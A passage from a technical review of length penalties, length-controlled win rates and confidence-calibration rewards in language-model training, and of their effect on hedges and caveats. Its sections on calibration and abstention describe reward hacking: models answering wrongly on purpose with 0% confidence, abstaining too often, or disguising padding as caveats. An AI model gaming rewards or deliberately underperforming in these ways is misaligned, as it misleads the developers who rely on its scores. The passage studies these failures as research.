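The Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each. If longer answers generally contain more useful caveats, the Arena's coefficient includes part of voters' opinion of those caveats. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and has a similar problem, since writing out a chain of reasoning, for example, could make an answer both longer and better.

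Versions of this control are still in use. Arena's *FAQ* describes style control as part of its rating system, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies it to a rival leaderboard. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), which tests ways of controlling length in training, reports both standard and length-controlled scores on Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge.

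The right control can differ between tasks. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added terms to several leaderboards for two newly discovered biases, one toward the answer on the left and the other toward models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

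### Counting hedges

Evaluators could add a term for hedging in the same way. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression can include other biases, and Li and colleagues suggest counting words associated with refusals. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the Arena's method to emoji and emotional tone, but not to hedges (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*).

The coefficient on a hedge count would show how a judge treats hedging when answers are equally long. Setting that term to zero would be riskier. In the first worked example, it would raise the controlled score from 45% back to 50%, but it would also remove any credit for well-placed hedges and any penalty for hedging everything. An evaluator who knew which answers were correct could estimate separate coefficients for hedges on right and wrong answers.

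No published study appears to compare hedge counts with length-controlled win rates. The closest is *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models learn harmful preferences, which counted hedge words in 799 pairs of responses. In the starting reward model, the difference in hedge words between paired responses had a correlation of 0.07 with the difference in their scores. The correlation rose to 0.26 after the model was trained on a control dataset in which the preferred responses were longer and more hedged.

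So a reward model can learn to favor hedged text if its training data favor it. But the study did not separate hedging from length in these correlations, and the original model's scores also rose with length. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that the model lowers scores for hedging but raises them for the added length.

### When a score becomes a pressure

A win rate affects a model's hedging only if developers use it to choose between models, adjust training or reward individual answers.

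Good evidence shows that developers use preference scores in these ways. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* describes saving versions of a model during training, comparing them by win rates from GPT-4 Turbo, and stopping when the average win rate fell. In April 2025, LMArena (now Arena) said that a version of Llama 4 that Meta had submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena has also reported running more than 300 tests of models before release. Those tests let developers select models by score, but they do not show how often developers do so.

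There is less evidence of selection by length-controlled scores in particular. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained on preferences fell the most in the rankings when they introduced the length control, which is consistent with developers having exploited the raw metric. But preference training also lengthens answers when developers don't intend it to, so the ranking changes do not prove that they exploited the metric.

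The choice of metric can decide which model looks better. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* compared ordinary DPO with a version that also trained on word limits, then tested both without any limit in the prompt:

| Starting model | Average words, ordinary → with limits | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 211 → 220 | 8.6 → 9.9 | 13.1 → 15.4 |
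| Llama 2 70B Chat | 218 → 242 | 12.6 → 12.9 | 23.3 → 20.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 188 → 158 | 7.8 → 7.2 | 13.9 → 15.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 308 → 285 | 25.8 → 22.7 | 26.3 → 26.5 |

In three of the four pairs, the wordier model had the higher raw score but the lower length-controlled score. Some of the differences are tiny. Nobody counted the caveats, so the briefer models may have left out only padding.

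Selecting between finished models probably does little to remove caveats that appear in few answers. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a raw win rate can be as high as 1.8 points. If a tenth of the answers contain caveats like the disliked ones in the first worked example, dropping them would raise the controlled score by about half a point, which is too small to detect reliably. Hedging in every answer would be much easier to detect and select against.

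The pressure is stronger when a win rate is the training reward, because it then acts on every answer. *SERL* (2025) trains a model both to write answers and to judge them. It rewards each answer for the comparisons it wins against other answers to the same prompt, counting only comparisons between answers of similar length. It multiplies the reward for each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's.

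Suppose all the competing answers have 100 words, and a 10-word caveat lengthens one of them to 110. Each of its wins then earns 0.91 instead of 1. If the answer would have won half its comparisons without the caveat, it has to win 55% with the caveat to earn the same reward. Part of this reduction may only offset the judge's remaining preference for length. If the judge has no such preference, or also gives lower scores to answers that express doubt, training would favor the answer without the caveat.

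## Length penalties that take content into account

Some researchers think the problem with per-token penalties is that they penalize every word equally. They propose corrections that depend on the prompt, on whether the answer is correct, on the reward model's internal activations, or on individual claims. Such a correction would resolve the concern about lost caveats only if it preserved useful caveats and still reduced padding.

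### Adjusting to the prompt

People want long answers to some questions and short answers to others. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a reward model that tries to learn the difference. Like *ODIN*, it has separate heads for quality and length. Instead of discarding the length head after training, Bu and colleagues keep it and add a prompt analyser, which reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score counts:

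$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r^L(x,y)$$

Here $w(x)$ is the analyser's output. It should be high for a request like "Explain to me like I'm five" and close to zero for a question about what makes garlic spicy.

They trained the model on WebGPT and compared it with *ODIN* and with an ordinary reward model trained on balanced data, in which the winning answer was longer as often as it was shorter.

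| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when raters chose the longer answer | Errors when raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| *ODIN* | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| With prompt analyser | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The two uniform corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where raters chose the longer answer, which Bu and colleagues call "length-sensitive". Despite the label, the raters may have chosen the longer answer because it was correct or contained a necessary exception, not because they wanted length. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors on these pairs, so the ordinary model's low error rate partly reflects its bias toward longer answers.

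Overall accuracy is a fairer measure. The uniform corrections lowered it by 3 to 4 points, while the prompt analyser raised it by 1. But with Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B as base models, the prompt analyser was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model, though still more accurate than both uniform corrections.

Bu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO. Answers averaged 198 tokens before training and 261 after ordinary training. The policy trained with the prompt analyser averaged 228 tokens. With GPT-4o as the judge, it won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%. The policy trained on the balanced-data reward averaged only 125 tokens, winning 25% of its comparisons and losing 45%. This fits the GRPO experiment, where the clearest damage came when a penalty made answers shorter than they had been before training.

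The prompt analyser cannot distinguish a caveat from padding because the answer is not part of its input. If it sets the value of each extra token at 0.02 points, 15 tokens of flattery and a 15-token exception both gain 0.30. It would probably also classify the question about Einstein and calculus as needing a short answer, so the length score would not favour the premise correction. Whether the correction survives depends on the quality head, as with *ODIN*.

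*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also adjusts to the prompt, but for tasks with checkable answers. It compares the accuracy of shorter and longer responses to the same question, then sets the reward to

$$r = y + d\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is its length and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length. The sign $d$ is +1 if longer responses are more accurate, −1 if shorter ones are, and 0 if there is no difference. The length term is never larger than 1, so a wrong response cannot outscore a correct one. This method bases the value of length on accuracy instead of raters' taste. But a caveat rarely changes whether the final answer is correct, so the method penalizes caveats along with everything else whenever shorter responses are more accurate.

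### Penalizing length only when the answer is right

Another approach is to wait until the model can do the task. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, found that a length reward applied from the start of training made responses collapse to very short ones, with unstable or falling accuracy. Their alternative applies only to correct responses, and only while accuracy in the current batch is within 5 percentage points of its best level so far. It also ignores small differences in length:

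$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } \ell \le \ell_{\min}+\tau \\[4pt] 0.5 - \dfrac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell$ is the response's length, $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest correct responses to the same prompt, and $\tau$ is the slack, which was 200 tokens for logic puzzles.

On those puzzles, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 93% accuracy, compared with 79% without a length reward and 68% to 82% with three other length rewards. Its responses were 40% shorter on average over training, and at the end they averaged 535 tokens instead of 2,632. In three mathematics set-ups, average length during training fell by 11% to 33%, and Yuan and colleagues report that accuracy held up.

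*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) separately tested rewarding brevity only in correct answers, which gave higher accuracy and shorter output than rewarding it in all answers. If wrong answers also earn the reward, a short wrong answer can score about as well as a long correct one, which weakens the incentive to shorten the correct ones.

The slack is the most useful part of this method for preserving caveats. Chat answers are much shorter than reasoning traces, so a slack of 20 tokens would be enough to exempt a 15-token caveat from the penalty, but it would also exempt 15 tokens of padding.

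The reward also drops sharply at the edge of the slack. Suppose the shortest correct response has 400 tokens, the longest has 1,000, and the slack is 200. A 600-token response gets 0.5, but a 601-token response gets only 0.165. A one-word hedge that took the response past 600 tokens would lower the reward twice as much as the next 100 tokens would.

Like any reward for correct final answers, this one gives no credit for hedges. It protects a premise correction only if the reference answer requires one. If the reference answer is "He never failed mathematics", then "Fifteen" is wrong and gains nothing from being short. But "Fifteen" passes if the reference answer is only an age, and the correction then counts as extra length.

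#### When the penalty turns against correct answers

A penalty restricted to correct answers can still discourage them. *Think Twice* (2026) describes this problem in a reward that gave a correct response 1 point if it was no longer than the median correct response, 0.5 if it was longer, and 0 if it was wrong. Training then compared each reward with the group average. With 16 responses to a prompt, the results are:

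| Correct responses | Average reward | Longer correct responses compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| 12 of 16 | 0.563 | −0.063 |
| 16 of 16 | 0.750 | −0.250 |

Once more than two-thirds of the responses are correct, training makes every longer correct response less likely, however good its reasoning. On easy questions, this would include answers that are longer because they mention an exception. A developer could prevent this by never letting the length term lower a correct response's score below the group average.

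*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* avoids the problem by using only bonuses, and extends the idea to open-ended questions. It first calculates each response's advantage from quality alone, $A^q_i$, then adds a bonus for brevity:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A^q_i + \lambda_g h_i$$

The coefficient $h_i$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is above 0 only for shorter responses that already have a positive quality advantage. The scale $\lambda_g$ sets the size of the bonus for each group of responses. A good response therefore keeps its full advantage even if it is long, and a bad response gets no bonus for being short.

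Training can still favor a bare answer over a careful one. Suppose the careful answer has an advantage of 0.5, and the bare one has an advantage of 0.3 plus a bonus of 0.4. Training reinforces both, but the bare one more. If the careful answer's quality score is below average because the answer expresses doubt, training discourages it, and this method does not prevent that.

### Changing the reward model itself

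All of these methods depend on the quality score, so a developer might correct it first. Fein and colleagues can remove both the length and hedging directions from a reward model's activations with little loss of general accuracy.

With the hedging direction removed, the reward models preferred a hedged wrong answer to the same answer without the hedge 46–70% of the time, up from 5–34% (averages over four datasets). They preferred a hedged right answer to an unhedged wrong one 49–75% of the time, up from 28–53%.

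When a reward model has overcorrected for length bias and scores long answers too low, removing the length direction can also raise those scores, which a per-token penalty cannot do. Removing it increased the AllenAI model's accuracy on lengthened correct answers to mathematics problems from 56.2% to 75.5%.

Removing both directions would therefore address the main mechanism by which an exact length correction turns against hedges. Padding would lose its bonus, and doubt would lose most of its penalty. But several gaps remain:

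- Fein and colleagues tested best-of-N selection only with the length direction removed, and did not train a policy with either change.
- The hedging direction comes from one stock phrase, so it may not cover a specific caveat such as "that date rests on his own recollection".
- A premise correction expresses no doubt, so removing the hedging direction gives it no particular protection.
- The changes generally narrowed the gap in reward between better and worse responses, which would weaken training at the same β.

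In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) build the correction into the reward model's training. They sort answers into groups by length and add a penalty when the distribution of rewards differs between groups. The basic form of this method treats every link between length and reward as spurious, so it can remove a justified advantage for longer answers, as post-hoc calibration can.

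A second version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. Preferred answers can then score higher than rejected ones at every length, so if careful answers are longer and are preferred more often, they can keep a higher average score. The same technique could make rewards independent of whether an answer contains a hedge, although the basic version would also remove any justified difference in reward, such as a lower average for hedged answers because they are wrong more often.

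### Charging by what the words do

The most direct solution would be to judge each part of an answer separately. *Know When to Stop* (2026) does something like this for reasoning traces. It gives full credit when the reasoning first reaches the correct answer, then less each time the model confirms it. If the credit halved each time, reaching the answer and confirming it twice would earn 1, 0.5 and 0.25. When the reasoning drifts away from a correct answer, the penalty per token grows as the drift continues.

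This method targets repetition rather than length itself, but it requires the correct answer and has no separate category for caveats. It could therefore classify a sentence explaining why the answer might be wrong as another confirmation, or as the start of a drift.

*ClaimDiff-RL* also judges claims one by one, but it needs an image to check them against. For text, *LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long answer. A fact-checker marks each statement as right or wrong, and the reward depends on the logarithm of the confidence given to the correct verdict. Before scaling, a statement with 90% confidence scores −0.11 if it is right and −2.30 if it is wrong, so the reward penalizes confident errors heavily.

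This reward encourages a model to show which statements are doubtful but does not cut padding. For example, a model can state the true sentence "Einstein was a famous physicist" with full confidence and lose almost no reward. *LoVeC* therefore combines the confidence reward with others, including one for informativeness.

No published method appears to exempt caveats from the token count, so nobody has tested whether this would work. A simple version would be

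$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)-n_{\mathrm{exempt}}(y)}{100}$$

where $n_{\mathrm{exempt}}$ counts the tokens in hedges, caveats and premise corrections. With λ = 8, the padded answer about Einstein would lose 2.24 points, as before. The careful answer would lose only 0.48, the same as the bare one, because 22 of its 28 words would be exempt.

It is hard to decide which words to exempt from the penalty. A list of phrases would miss most factual exceptions, and a measure of information mass would give almost no weight to "probably". An AI judge could do better, but a policy could learn to write padding that the judge accepts as a caveat, such as "though of course every situation is different".

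### If hedges are free, why not hedge everything?

When hedges carry no penalty, a model can add "I may be wrong" to every answer. It then never makes an unqualified mistake, but its readers can no longer tell which answers to doubt. A limit on the number of hedges, like the discount in *ClaimDiff-RL*, reduces this problem but also removes some justified hedges.

A better solution is to reward accurate confidence, so that too much doubt costs as much as too little. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, does this. If a model states confidence $q$, its loss is $(1-q)^2$ when the answer is right and $q^2$ when it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected loss is

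$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on what the model states, and the first is zero only when $q = p$. Honesty is therefore the best policy. For an answer with a true chance of 0.6:

| Stated confidence | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |

The Brier score also penalizes hedging everything equally, which ECE can miss. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 30% chance on the other half. If it states these chances, its average Brier loss is 0.15. If it states 60% every time, its ECE is zero, because 60% is its overall accuracy, but its average Brier loss rises to 0.24.

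#### Adding a reward for being right

The Brier score has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. It can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and have no loss at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a correct answer, in a method called RLCR:

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} - (q-\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}})^2$$

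The symbol $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's stated confidence equals its chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if the model states 60%, and 0.27 if it states 90%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has a reward of 0.

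Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions to be answered from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
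| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get those last two scores if every answer had full confidence. RLCR largely fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems, it lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

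A length penalty should also interfere less with numerical confidence than with hedges in prose. "60%" is as short as "90%", so the penalty gives the model no reason to prefer the higher number, whereas "I am not sure, but I think it is 12" is longer than "12". The penalty could still shorten the reasoning the model uses to work out its confidence. Damani and colleagues did not test RLCR with a length penalty.

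#### How much weight to give confidence

The balance between correctness and confidence matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on a similar version of HotpotQA with different rewards. The table shows accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
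|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, equal weight | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, double weight on Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the Brier score was the only reward, the model stopped giving right answers. When the score has double weight, the expected reward for an honest answer is $p(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the chance of being right. This is negative when $p$ is below one half, so the model earns more by answering wrongly on purpose. Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions. Tan and colleagues found that models exploiting such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The same double weight did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems, so this incentive does not always lead to bad behaviour.

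*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a simpler set-up that rewards only the confidence a model states in an answer it has already given, so the reward has no direct role in choosing the answer.

### Learning when not to answer

Some methods train a model to abstain instead of stating its confidence as a number. A typical reward gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I don't know". Here λ penalizes errors, not length. A model that maximizes expected reward would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1+λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 80% for λ = 4.

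Training can go wrong even when the incentive is right. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard questions where answering everything would lose points. On 500 questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer them, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

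The hard questions caused the collapse. The model learned to abstain after making errors on them, then began abstaining on questions it could answer. Once it almost never answered, it got almost no reward signal that could reverse this, and the KL term's pull towards the starting model faded too. The model did not collapse when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A larger, seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

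This is an extreme form of the "hedge everything" problem. To solve it, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question and report its confidence, train it with a Brier score plus a larger reward for correctness, and withhold low-confidence answers only after training. The smaller model then answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so they did not show that the model would express the same confidence in words.

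Training a model directly to abstain can also work. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), the user states the accuracy they require, and the model decides whether to answer. As the required accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a four-billion-parameter model abstained rose from 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

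Earlier attempts had failed because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. If half the responses are right and half are wrong, the division turns the advantages into +1 and −1 whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9, so the model cannot learn that one user is more cautious than another. He et al. removed the division.

They also compared their method with RLCR, using an overall score that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones more heavily at higher targets. Their method scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236), while RLCR scored higher with the smaller one (0.235 against 0.214).

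A length penalty would raise the confidence a model needs before it should answer, because abstentions are shorter than full answers. Under the reward with a penalty for errors, suppose the user's target is 50% and a full answer loses 0.1 points more for length than an abstention. The model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 55%.

### What confidence rewards leave out

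All these rewards depend on knowing whether an answer is right, which is possible for trivia, mathematics and some factual claims, but not for most advice or open-ended questions. PPO-M and PPO-C rely instead on raters' choices or reward scores, which may themselves favor longer answers. An AI judge could grade open-ended answers, but Che and colleagues warn that a judge that gives credit for hedged text weakens the incentive for honest confidence.

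Most of these methods also train a model to give a numerical confidence or to abstain, but not how to word its answers, so hedges could still disappear from ordinary conversation. They give the model no reason to include a factual exception unless the grader marks the answer wrong for omitting it.

It is also unclear what counts as a right answer to a question with a false premise. Tan and colleagues leave open a similar problem with missing information. A model could say with 100% confidence that it lacks the information, or guess and state a confidence near zero. Both responses are honest, but only the first tells the reader what is wrong with the question.

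### The remedies compared

The table gives the likely effect of each remedy if a developer used it to correct for length or added it to a length penalty. Most of these effects are inferred from how the methods work, because few studies have measured hedges or premise corrections.

| Remedy | What it depends on | Hedges | Premise corrections | Calibration | How a model could exploit it | What researchers have tested |
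|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt analyser (Bu and colleagues) | The prompt | Treated like padding | Treated like padding | No direct effect | Pad answers where length earns more | Length and win rates of trained policies |
| Penalty on correct answers only (Yuan and colleagues) | Whether the final answer is right | Spared only within the slack | Protected if the reference answer requires them | No direct effect | Give the bare answer | Logic and mathematics |
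| Bonus for short, good answers (*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*) | A quality score | Protected if the score rewards them | Protected if the score rewards them | No direct effect | Exploit biases in the quality score | Open-ended questions |
| Removing the length and hedging directions (Fein and colleagues) | The reward model's activations | Most of the penalty removed | No particular protection | Unknown in a trained policy | Hedge more often, at little cost | Reward model scores, with no policy trained |
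| Exempting caveats from the token count | What the words do | Protected | Protected | No direct effect | Disguise padding as caveats | Apparently nothing |
| Confidence for each statement (*LoVeC*) | Whether each statement is right | Replaced by numbers | No particular protection | Trained directly | Add obvious true statements | Long answers with fact-checking |
| Reward for correctness and confidence (Damani and colleagues) | The answer and the stated confidence | Not trained | Protected if the reference answer requires them | Trained directly | Fail on purpose, if confidence has too much weight | Question answering and mathematics, without a length penalty |
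| User-set accuracy target (He and colleagues) | Whether the model answers, and whether it is right | Replaced by abstention | Protected if the reference answer requires them | Trained through abstention | Abstain too often | Eight benchmarks, without a length penalty |
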